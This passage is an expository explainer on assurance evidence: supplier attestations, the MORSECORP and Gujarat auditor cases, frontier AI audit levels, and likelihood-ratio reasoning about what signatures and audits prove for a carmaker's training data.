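The law can also penalise false statements. Software suppliers use a US government form to attest to how they develop their products. The form is set out in the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company signs it. Anyone who wilfully gives false information on the form may be committing a federal crime.

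The wording is loose enough that a company with patchy records could honestly sign the attestation. The executive attests "to the best of my knowledge" that the company follows the listed practices. These include making a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, and keeping provenance for its own code and third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible".

A chief executive who signs the form probably hasn't watched the build servers, so they are relying on what the staff reported. The government agency sees only the form. A supplier can instead attach an assessment by an approved outside assessor, in which case nobody at the company has to sign. The assessor must cover every practice on the form, but the instructions don't specify which machines or records it has to examine.

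The form also differs from the attestations in earlier sections because it identifies software by name and version, with no digest. It describes the supplier's practices and, once signed, covers later versions, including those not yet written, until the supplier gives notice that its practices have changed.

Federal agencies could generally use software covered by the rules only if its producer had attested, though they could seek waivers. OMB, the White House budget office, rescinded this requirement on 23 January 2026 in its memo *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). It called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and said the policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, and each must set its own policy according to its risks.

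In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner disputed on behalf of SAFECode, an industry body, that the form was burdensome, arguing that companies with mature security programmes would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. SAFECode's main worry had been that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. CISA estimated that the form takes three hours and twenty minutes to complete, which doesn't include the cost of adopting the practices. None of this shows whether the form improved security. "Unproven" therefore seems fair, though the memo gives no evidence that the new approach works better.

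### The MORSECORP scores

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to implement a set of NIST security controls. From November 2020, defence contractors also had to post a score between −203 and 110 for how fully they had implemented the controls.

The dates are in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025).

| Date | Event |
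|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP posts a score of 104 |
| May 2022 | It hires an outside consultant to look for gaps |
| July 2022 | The consultant reports a score of −142, with about 22% of the controls fully in place |
| January 2023 | A whistleblower sues on the government's behalf |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP replaces the 104 with a new outside score of 57 |
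| May 2024 | It posts an outside score of 110 |

The whistleblower was MORSECORP's head of security, according to the law firm Foley (2025). The company agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* reports that the whistleblower's share was $851,000.

MORSECORP admitted the facts about its scores and controls, but the claim that it defrauded the government remains an allegation. The two scores are eighteen months apart, so the consultant's figure doesn't show exactly what an accurate score would have been in January 2021. But MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023, and a real drop of 246 points in eighteen months would be hard to explain. The case shows how far apart a self-assessment and an outside assessment can be, but not how often this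 happens, because companies whose staff never sue don't appear in settlements.

MORSECORP hired the consultant itself. If the consultant worked under the company's control, ISO/IEC would class that assessment as first-party too. It was still far more informative than the company's own score, probably because the company had paid the consultant to find gaps.

But the consultant reported the lower score to MORSECORP, and the government's system kept showing 104 for almost eleven months. According to the law firm Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first settlement of its kind to rest on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one. A carmaker that wants to benefit from an outside audit of a supplier should have the auditor send the report directly to the carmaker, because the supplier may withhold unfavorable reports.

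The threat of liability did not prevent the 104 from being wrong or get it corrected quickly. The case began only when an insider with access to the facts came forward under a law that rewards insiders for doing so. In the earlier calculation about lying suppliers, whistleblowers raise the probability that somebody discovers a false statement. The carmaker can't create a whistleblower law, but its contract can require the supplier to give annotators a way to report problems directly to the carmaker.

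### The Gujarat trial

A randomised trial gives much better evidence than a lawsuit of how outside auditors behave. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, take measurements, and report them to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

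The safeguards were good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

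Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
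- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time, which was enough to cover the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings at the same spot, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

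Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could see what the usual system produced. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors also reported suspiciously many plants just under the limit. They placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

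Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-checks at these plants were within the limit, compared with about 84% of the auditors' readings. The researchers use this gap of 29 percentage points to measure false reports of compliance. Under the new arrangement, the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%.

Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain this, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Higher pay alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the old practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

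About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The effect on pollution is therefore less certain than the effect on the auditors' honesty, which was very large.

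The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, which is the main weakness for anyone who wants to copy the scheme. Non-randomised comparisons offer hints about two of the changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also seemed to report more accurately at plants still under the old rules.

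The new rules didn't end false reporting. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors, and a dataset auditor in Europe works under different laws and for different clients. But the carmaker's auditor would face the same temptation to report falsely if the supplier chose and paid it.

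### Why the four changes belong together

The reasoning behind the trial can be put as a small calculation, much like the earlier one for a lying supplier. Let *b* be the profit an auditor expects from future work if it pleases its client, *c* what it saves by skipping the real checks, *q* the probability that somebody finds out, and *L* what it then loses. An auditor that cares only about money will write a false favourable report if

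*b* + *c* > *q* × *L*

Random assignment at a fixed fee brings *b* close to zero, since the client can't reward leniency by hiring the auditor again. Back-checks raise *q*, and paying auditors for accuracy adds to *L*. The fixed fee doesn't appear in the inequality, but if it doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit, auditors will soon stop doing honest audits.

Suppose the supplier's auditor expects €30,000 of profit from future contracts and saves €10,000 by not relabelling any images. If exposure would cost it €500,000, the auditor is financially better off being honest only when the probability of exposure, *q*, is above 8%. Where nobody repeats an auditor's work, *q* is probably well below that. An auditor can have this incentive to be dishonest and still meet the ISO/IEC definition of independence.

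Changing one term of an auditor's arrangement may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and that a plant could undermine the effect of higher auditor pay by paying the auditor on the side.

Back-checks ought to work better on a dataset than on a plant's emissions. Emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the auditor cheated. The images in a dataset don't change, and the second reviewer can use digests to confirm that the images and labels are the ones the auditor examined. If the auditor passes ten plainly wrong labels without looking, and the carmaker has someone repeat a random 20% of the auditor's checks, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the repeated checks include none of the ten.

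### Outsiders who only read the documents

An honest, well-paid auditor may still add little evidence. Suppose the supplier's quality report gives three annotators per image, and the auditor reads the report, finds it complete and well organised, and signs a statement that three people looked at each image. If the supplier had quietly dropped the third annotator, the report and the auditor's statement would both read the same. In the notation used earlier, the carmaker now has "the auditor says *n*", but the auditor's only ground for it is "the supplier says *n*", so the second signature makes the claim look better supported than it is.

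The labelling firm's invoices are harder to falsify than a quality report because the firm keeps copies. The firm also writes them to get paid, whereas a quality report is meant to persuade customers. At the earlier price of 5 cents per image, having three annotators label the whole dataset would cost €60,000, so an invoice for €40,000 would suggest that there were only two. An auditor could discover this without looking at any images, if the supplier or the labelling firm provides the invoices.

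So the carmaker should ask what the auditor would have written if the claim had been false. An auditor that relabels a sample of images would have reported a high error rate, and one that compares invoices would have reported a shortfall. An auditor that only checks whether the quality report has all its sections would have written the same thing either way, so its signature gives the carmaker almost no new reason to believe the claim.

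### Audits of frontier AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They write that many current assessments use only public information, and that when a company grants deeper access, it can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the public sees the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

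| Level | What the auditor would have to go on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about one system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, covering the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Progressively less taken for granted. At AAL-4, enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

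The non-public information could include the models' internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial supports both ideas, though it tested them on pollution audits. Some contributors may be biased in the other direction, because they work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still worth considering, because they would make an assessor's shallow audit as easy to spot as a company's secrecy.

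A reader can judge roughly how much the auditor saw from a stated level, but not from the phrase "independently audited". At AAL-1, a reader should expect the auditor to have missed anything that the company left out on purpose and that doesn't show in the system's behaviour. An Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028, but an audit can be annual and independent however much the auditor gets to see, so two audits under such a requirement could deserve very different amounts of trust.

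A yearly date also poorly predicts when an audit becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops holding. This is easy for the detector's data, because an auditor's statement that identifies the dataset by digest stops applying as soon as somebody changes a label.

### Who should vouch for the detector's data

The carmaker already has the delivered images, labels and weights, so it doesn't need the supplier's permission to have anyone examine them. It can't see the material the supplier kept, including the rejected pictures, labelling logs, invoices and consent forms. A supplier may not want to show these to a customer, who might use them to bargain over the price or pass them to a competitor. It may be more willing to admit an auditor who works on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. That access is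 a better reason to use a third party than any general advantage outsiders may have.

| Statement | Supplier alone? | What else the carmaker needs |
|---|---|---|
| These are the digests of the delivered files | Yes | Nothing, since it can recompute them |
| These are the weaknesses we know of | Yes | Its own tests, because the list may be incomplete |
| The pictures come from these cities | Usually | A spot check of street signs and shop fronts |
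| Three people labelled each image | No | An outsider with access to the labelling firm's logs and invoices |
| We discarded only unusable pictures | No | An outsider with access to the rejected pictures and the vans' own records |
| The people pictured consented | No | An outsider who can read the consent forms and contact a sample of the people |
| At most 1% of the labels are wrong | No | Fresh labels on a random sample, from people who don't work for the supplier |
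| The data suits the roads where the car will drive | No | The carmaker's own study of those roads |

A row needs an outsider when the supplier gains from a false statement and the carmaker can't detect it from the delivered files. The discarded pictures are the hardest to check, because an auditor may find only blurred frames in the folder of rejects after the supplier has deleted the rest. If the vans signed a count of the pictures they took, the auditor can compare it with the total number of delivered and rejected pictures to see whether any are missing.

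The carmaker could itself hire reviewers to check the label error rate. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, this would be a second-party check if the reviewers act under the carmaker's control. It would probably still be more informative than certification by an auditor the supplier chose, because the reviewers would look at the images and the supplier would have no say in whether they are hired again. The carmaker should set their fee in advance, high enough to pay for careful work, and have a second group repeat part of the review.

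The last row needs a qualification. The carmaker knows its markets better than any auditor, and it has good reason to get the study right because it would pay for a recall. But it also wants to start selling the car in March, and engineers who conclude that the data covers Norwegian winters well enough are vouching for their own company's product. The carmaker should pay someone with no stake in the launch date to check that conclusion too, by examining the driving records and repeating the comparison.

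## How much weight a valid signature carries

An auditor's signature adds little if the auditor would have signed the same report had the claim been false. The same test applies to any evidence, including the result of a signature check, and probability theory can put numbers on it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, except where a source is named.

### The likelihood ratio

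Let *C* be a claim, ¬*C* its denial and *E* a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

LR = P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*)

The bar means "given". Multiplying a belief's odds by this ratio gives its updated odds. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

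The statistician I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of this ratio, an idea from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War. This weight is zero for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In base 10, a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of the claim by ten.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe several other confirmation measures, as philosophers call such formulas. Keynes's measure, from 1921, compares belief after the evidence with belief before it:

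log [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)]

Kemeny and Oppenheim's, from 1952, uses the same two probabilities as Good's but always lies between −1 and 1:

[P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | ¬*C*)] / [P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | ¬*C*)]

These measures can rank evidence differently, though Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. They see some value in using more than one, because each makes the assessor consider something different. Good's measure requires the assessor to judge what would happen if the claim were false, a step that people building a case for their own product tend to skip.

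The probability of a claim after seeing the evidence doesn't show how much the evidence contributed, because the probability may have been high already. If the carmaker was 95% sure that the data was clean before it checked anything, it can write "95% confidence, evidence: valid signature" even if the signature added nothing to its confidence.

### One signature, three claims

Let *E* be the result that the supplier's signature verifies and every file matches the signed list.

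| Claim | P(*E* \| *C*) | P(*E* \| ¬*C*) | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure (base 10) | Kemeny and Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The files are unaltered since signing | 0.999 | 0.001 | 999 | 3.0 | 0.998 |
| The data held no poisoned samples at signing | 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.009 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| The data is representative | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false, because an altered file would pass only if someone had stolen the key or the verifier was faulty. The evidence raises a belief of 0.95 to 0.99995.

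In the second row, the signature verifies almost every time, whether or not somebody planted images before signing. The figure is 0.99 to allow for the possibility that a supplier careless enough to let in poisoned images may also be slightly more likely to botch its signing. A belief of 0.95 rises to 0.9504. In the third row the belief doesn't change, because the lack of night images doesn't affect whether a signature verifies.

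A low score on Keynes's measure can mean either that the evidence was weak or that there was little doubt left to remove. If the carmaker already gives a claim a probability of 0.95, even conclusive evidence scores only log(1/0.95), or 0.022, and the signature in the first row scores almost exactly that.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence against the useful claim (here, "the data is adequate") rather than the measured one ("the signature verifies"). An assessor who scores a passed check only against the measured claim will give it the highest possible mark, and may then apply the same mark to the useful claim. The likelihood ratio for the useful claim is close to 1, because a signature is about as likely to verify when the data is inadequate as when it is adequate.

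Combining two claims can hide the same mistake. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but no more likely to be red. Suppose the carmaker puts the probability that a downloaded dataset is unaltered at 0.5 and the probability that it is representative at 0.6, and treats the two as independent. A valid signature raises the probability of "unaltered and representative" from 0.30 to 0.60. This seems to double the case for good data, but the probability that the data is representative is still 0.6, so each half of the claim needs its own evidence.

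Evidence about the wrong version can also have no weight. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) consider a test oracle that engineers validated thoroughly against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the old results would look the same whether or not the oracle handles the changes correctly, so Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is zero. A signed audit of last year's images has the same weakness when it is used as evidence about images that the supplier added this year.

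### The same cryptography, two pipelines

A provenance statement can be almost worthless or very informative, depending on the process that produced it. Suppose that, before seeing a statement, the carmaker assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the supplier trained the delivered weights with the version of the code that the supplier's reviewers approved. Let *E* be the arrival of a validly signed statement that names the approved version.

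One supplier uses a script that copies the approved version's digest into every statement and signs the result. If the claim is true, the statement arrives with probability 0.99. If an engineer trained from an unreviewed copy, the script still produces the same statement with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, so the carmaker's belief in the claim rises from 0.8 to about 0.815.

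Another supplier trains on an isolated platform that fetches the code itself and records what it fetched. The statement again arrives with probability 0.99 if the claim is true, but with probability 0.02 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 49.5, which raises the belief to about 0.995.

The two signatures can look the same, so the carmaker has to estimate these probabilities from what it knows about each pipeline. If the chance of a false statement getting through the platform were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the belief would rise only to 0.952. After the TanStack attack, an estimate as low as 0.02 needs evidence that the platform keeps an attacker's code out of its jobs. The estimate for the template doesn't need to be as precise, because any high probability of a false statement gives a ratio close to 1.

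### More signatures from one pipeline

Suppliers can produce signatures in bulk, and a folder with fifty valid attestations looks better than a folder with one. Whether it is better depends on how the attestations relate to each other. If *E*₁ is the evidence that the carmaker has already accepted and *E*₂ is the next item, the chain rule of probability gives

P(*C* | *E*₂ ∧ *E*₁) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* ∧ *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

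where ∧ means "and". The left side is the factor by which the new item raises the belief. The top of the right side can't exceed 1, so the factor can't exceed 1/P(*E*₂ | *E*₁). If one script signs everything, the second signature is nearly certain once the first has verified. With P(*E*₂ | *E*₁) at 0.999, the second signature can raise a belief of 0.815 to 0.816 at the very most.

An assessor who mistakenly treats fifty template statements as independent will multiply the odds by 1.1 fifty times, a factor of about 117. This raises their belief from 0.8 to 0.998, higher than the isolated platform did, even though the statements came from a script that would have printed the same line anyway.

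New evidence adds most when the carmaker wouldn't expect it from the existing evidence alone, but would expect it if the claim were also true. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that has passed many tests. Another pass would be no surprise, so they suggest looking for a different kind of evidence, such as analyzing the code without running it.

In the detector example, the carmaker has read the supplier's template and assigns a probability of 0.815 to the claim that three people labelled each image. It then gets the labelling firm's own access logs, which show three accounts per image. Suppose the logs would show this with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, whatever the template contains. The carmaker's probability for the claim then rises to 0.954, a far larger increase than another signed copy of the template would justify. If the supplier had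 generated the "logs" from its own quality report, they would be almost as likely to show three accounts per image when the claim is false, and the probability would barely rise.

Some methods for calculating confidence provide for this dependence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for the claim and *s* against, and the usual settings for a yes-or-no claim,

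belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)  and  uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The fifty template statements give a belief of 0.96 and an uncertainty of 0.04 if they are counted as fifty pieces of evidence, but 0.33 and 0.67 if they are counted as one. Subjective logic has separate rules for combining independent and dependent opinions, but the person doing the calculation still has to notice when opinions are dependent. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent only if they are based on information that does not overlap. They concede that real arguments often break the assumption of independence, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset.

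### Doubts add up

The carmaker needs all five claims in the chain to be true. Suppose it has done the work to support each one and still has these doubts.

| Claim | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|
| The bytes are unaltered | 0.001 |
| The supplier signed | 0.005 |
| The provenance statement is true | 0.05 |
| The data is clean | 0.05 |
| The data is representative | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.206 |

The chain breaks if at least one claim is false, and the probability of that can't be greater than the sum of the separate doubts:

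P(*C*₁ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ) ≥ 1 − [P(¬*C*₁) + … + P(¬*C*ₙ)]

So the carmaker's confidence that all five claims are true is only guaranteed to be at least 0.794, even though it is at least 90% sure of each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence among the assumptions behind this bound, but the bound holds however the claims depend on each other. Confidence is lowest when no two of the claims can be false at once.

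If the claims are independent, their probabilities multiply to 0.807. Bloomfield and Rushby expect any good estimate to lie between the sum-of-doubts figure and this product. That is reasonable for many arguments, but not all. If most of the possible errors in the provenance, labels and coverage would come from one careless manager, they will tend to occur together, and the probability that all the claims are true can be higher than the product. It can't be higher than 0.90, the probability of the weakest claim.

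Suppose the carmaker buys better key storage and a better verifier, and cuts the first doubt a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.000001. The guaranteed confidence rises from 0.794 to 0.795. Halving the doubt about whether the data is representative, perhaps by collecting more night images, would raise it to 0.844.

Adding the doubts also shows how hard it is to reach high overall confidence. To guarantee 0.95, the five doubts can total at most 0.05, but the last one alone is 0.10. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports the same difficulty with a small fragment of an argument about cyber misuse. The fragment's seven components would each have needed a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole fragment to reach 95%. With the study's initial illustrative values, multiplying the confidences gave 0.2, and subtracting the total doubt from 1 gave a negative number, which the study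 rounded up to zero.

### Failed and missing signatures

Evidence that almost always turns up carries little weight, but its absence can carry a lot. In the first table, the signature fails with probability 0.001 if the data held no poison and 0.01 if it did. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the carmaker's belief in poison-free data from 0.95 to 0.66. A pass raises that belief by less than 0.001.

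The 0.66 figure is fragile because it depends on the ratio of two very small failure probabilities that nobody has measured. If the signature verified with probability 0.998 for poisoned data instead of 0.99, a failure would reduce the belief only to 0.905, and the weight of a pass would hardly change.

A failure is much stronger evidence that someone altered the files, with a ratio of 999 in favour of alteration. But if only one delivery in 10,000 is altered, the probability of alteration after a failure is still only about 9%. In the other cases, the certificate may have expired or the carmaker may have used the wrong public key. Bloomfield and Rushby cite experiments showing that people are bad at this sort of calculation. The experiments described a medical test that never misses a disease affecting 1% of the population but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone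 who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but the subjects' answers averaged 85%.

The carmaker should still refuse the files, because downloading them again and repeating the check takes little effort, whereas running altered weights could kill someone. It should also find out why the check failed. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, write that accepted safety practice is to investigate the cause of an undesired result before deciding to overlook it. They are writing about tests, reviews and analyses, but the same practice should apply to a signature check that fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday, since the pass doesn't explain the earlier failure.

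How much a missing signature matters depends on how often the sender signs. Suppose the supplier signed its last sixty deliveries and the next one arrives unsigned. Suppose also that an honest supplier forgets to sign 1% of the time, while an attacker who has replaced the files and lacks the key leaves the signature off 90% of the time. If the carmaker was 99% sure the delivery was genuine, it should now be only 52% sure. With a publisher who signs about half of its releases, a missing signature might lower the carmaker's confidence only from 99% to 98%. If the developer of the pretrained network has never signed anything, the absence should not change the carmaker's confidence.

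Checking signatures loses most of its value if the program also accepts unsigned files, because an attacker without the key can delete the signature. The carmaker therefore has to decide in advance which suppliers must sign.

### Can anybody calculate confidence?

Researchers have proposed many ways to feed all of this into software and get a single number for the whole safety argument. Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined twelve of them, looking for cases where each gave an implausible answer, and found such cases for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that could be repeated, and the third's example didn't lend itself to a fair test. Bloomfield and Rushby summarize this as all of the methods failing, which slightly overstates the result.

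In one case, an argument covered 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard was changed from good to very bad, the calculated support for "all hazards are dealt with" fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. Merging nineteen of the hazards into one lowered the support to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about it stayed the same. With another method, confidence that the system was safe was 90% when the analyst was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and 86% when the analyst was almost certain that it was incomplete.

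Signatures can easily cause the first of these faults, because they are easy to produce and nearly always verify. One of the twelve methods takes a weighted average. If twenty valid signatures each score 1 and a failed label audit scores 0, with equal weights, the average is 0.95. Adding doubts avoids this, since a single false claim brings the guaranteed confidence to zero. But it still has the second fault. If an analyst splits "the data is clean" into ten narrower claims and assigns each a doubt of 0.05 out of habit, the total doubt rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

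Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they used one calculation to judge both whether an argument was sound and how confident to be in it. Their own approach is to check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. This would block the safety argument with an incomplete list of hazards before anyone calculated confidence in it. When they replied in 2022, their diagnosis was plausible but untested, and they still intended to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their tools were finished.

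They also recommend mostly qualitative judgements, and use calculations as "what if" experiments to train those judgements. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, they attach little significance to the absolute value calculated for the top-level claim, and use it to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help.

Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. Herd and colleagues want the calculation to follow the structure of the argument exactly, with a value for the strength of each link as well as for each piece of evidence. In their example, they gave every link a belief of 0.95. With perfect evidence at the bottom, the belief in the top claim was 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 was uncertainty. This is a sensible way to treat a flawless signature that supports a claim only indirectly. But they chose the 0.95 themselves, and they admit that a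 large argument needs a great many such values.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose replacing the numbers with three values. They mark a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports it, and uncertain otherwise. Strong knowledge requires a trusted source, enough representative evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation and a sound method. A signature helps to identify the source but does little to establish the other three.

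Hafver and colleagues use a rule that suits signatures well. If the justification for an inference is false or uncertain, the conclusion becomes uncertain, whatever the evidence. Suppose an audit found almost no wrong labels, but the digests show that the auditors examined a different set of images. The claim that the delivered labels are clean is then uncertain. Multiplying probabilities would give that claim a probability of zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the labels are bad. The drawback of the rule is that one uncertain claim usually makes the top claim uncertain too, without showing which uncertainty matters most. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with uncertainties left in it. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

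Someone also has to supply the starting numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tested getting estimates from 50 copies of a language model, each playing a different expert, over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the copies' combined estimates were better calibrated than those of a forecasting website. When the method was applied to doubts about a safety argument, repeated runs gave similar answers. That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because copies of one model share mistakes, much as signatures produced by one script all repeat the script's errors.

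Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety arguments or similar documents. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods for assessing confidence, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used such a method on a real system. Some felt that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers and regulators might trust it. The researchers recruited from their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, but the worry is reasonable. A carmaker that put "79.4% confidence" in its safety argument would have trouble explaining to a regulator where the 0.05 for clean data came from.

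It can defend a comparison more easily. Suppose it has money for either better key storage or more night images, and every doubt in the table could be wrong by a factor of three. The doubt about altered bytes might then be as high as 0.003, so better key storage would gain at most 0.003, even if it removed that doubt entirely. The doubt about representative data might be as low as 0.033, and halving it with more night images would still gain about 0.017. The night images are therefore the better purchase even with errors that large, provided they would halve the doubt.

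## Recording what remains unproved

Even after buying more night images, the carmaker will have doubts it can't remove at a reasonable cost. For example, it doesn't know which pictures the pretrained network's developer used, and the developer may not have kept a list. The confidence argument needs a record of such gaps, with a plan for closing each one or a reason for tolerating it.

### Deciding whether a gap is acceptable

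Hawkins and colleagues expect every real argument to contain assurance deficits. At each assurance claim point, the argument's author has to argue that the remaining deficits are too small to cause concern.

A deficit shows where to look for counter-evidence. Suppose engineers claim that a function always returns a value, but nobody has analysed the paths through its code. Hawkins and colleagues would ask how likely such an analysis would be to find an infinite loop, and how much of the safety argument would suffer if the claim were false. In their insulin pump example, a corrupted design document would do little damage to the argument, because testing the finished pump would reveal the error.

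They list four ways to reduce a deficit, which look like this for the detector:

- Change the design, for example by adding a radar that can brake without the camera.
- Change the operation, for example by limiting the detector to daylight.
- Change the safety argument, for example by adding an independent source of evidence.
- Add evidence to the confidence argument, for example by relabelling more images.

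Nobody can close every gap, so the author eventually has to justify stopping. Hawkins and colleagues say the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk, which experts judge from how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would damage the main argument. To accept a deficit using their template, the author must claim that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the argument's sensitivity to the deficit is low, or both.

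The first of these claims is easy to abuse. For the pump's design document, the supporting evidence is that nobody has reported relevant faults in the word processor. That is reasonable for a popular program, since its users would probably notice corrupted documents. "Nobody has reported a backdoor in the pretrained network" is much weaker evidence, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone happens to use the trigger. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS* (2026), a paper on automated tests that run across several devices, counts the absence of an expected event as a failure only after a complete period of observation. The carmaker should similarly ask who looked for a backdoor, and for how long, before treating the lack of reports as evidence.

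### Doubts as defeaters

Hawkins and colleagues start from the assertions in an argument and ask what is missing. In Assurance 2.0, people also attack the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a doubt as a suspicion that some part of the case is inadequate or wrong, which investigation should turn into a defeater with a definite target. For example, "the detector misses too many people at night" rebuts a claim, "the auditors examined the wrong images" undermines evidence, and "clean images don't guarantee clean weights" undercuts the inference from evidence to claim.

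The developers can answer a defeater with a counterargument. If the defeater exposes a missing assumption, they can add and justify that assumption. If it exposes a real flaw, they have to change the argument, the system or both. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping the defeater and its answer on file even if the doubt turns out to be unfounded, because a reviewer will probably have the same doubt.

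Some defeaters have no complete answer, and these become residual doubts. The developers estimate the risk of each, as likelihood multiplied by consequences, and grade it:

| Grade | Meaning | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The risk exceeds the threshold for concern by itself | The developers eliminate or reduce it, and cannot accept it as residual |
| Minor | The risk is below the threshold, but many such risks together might exceed it | The developers track the total |
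| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | The developers record it |

The middle grade is needed because small doubts add up, as the five in the chain of claims did.

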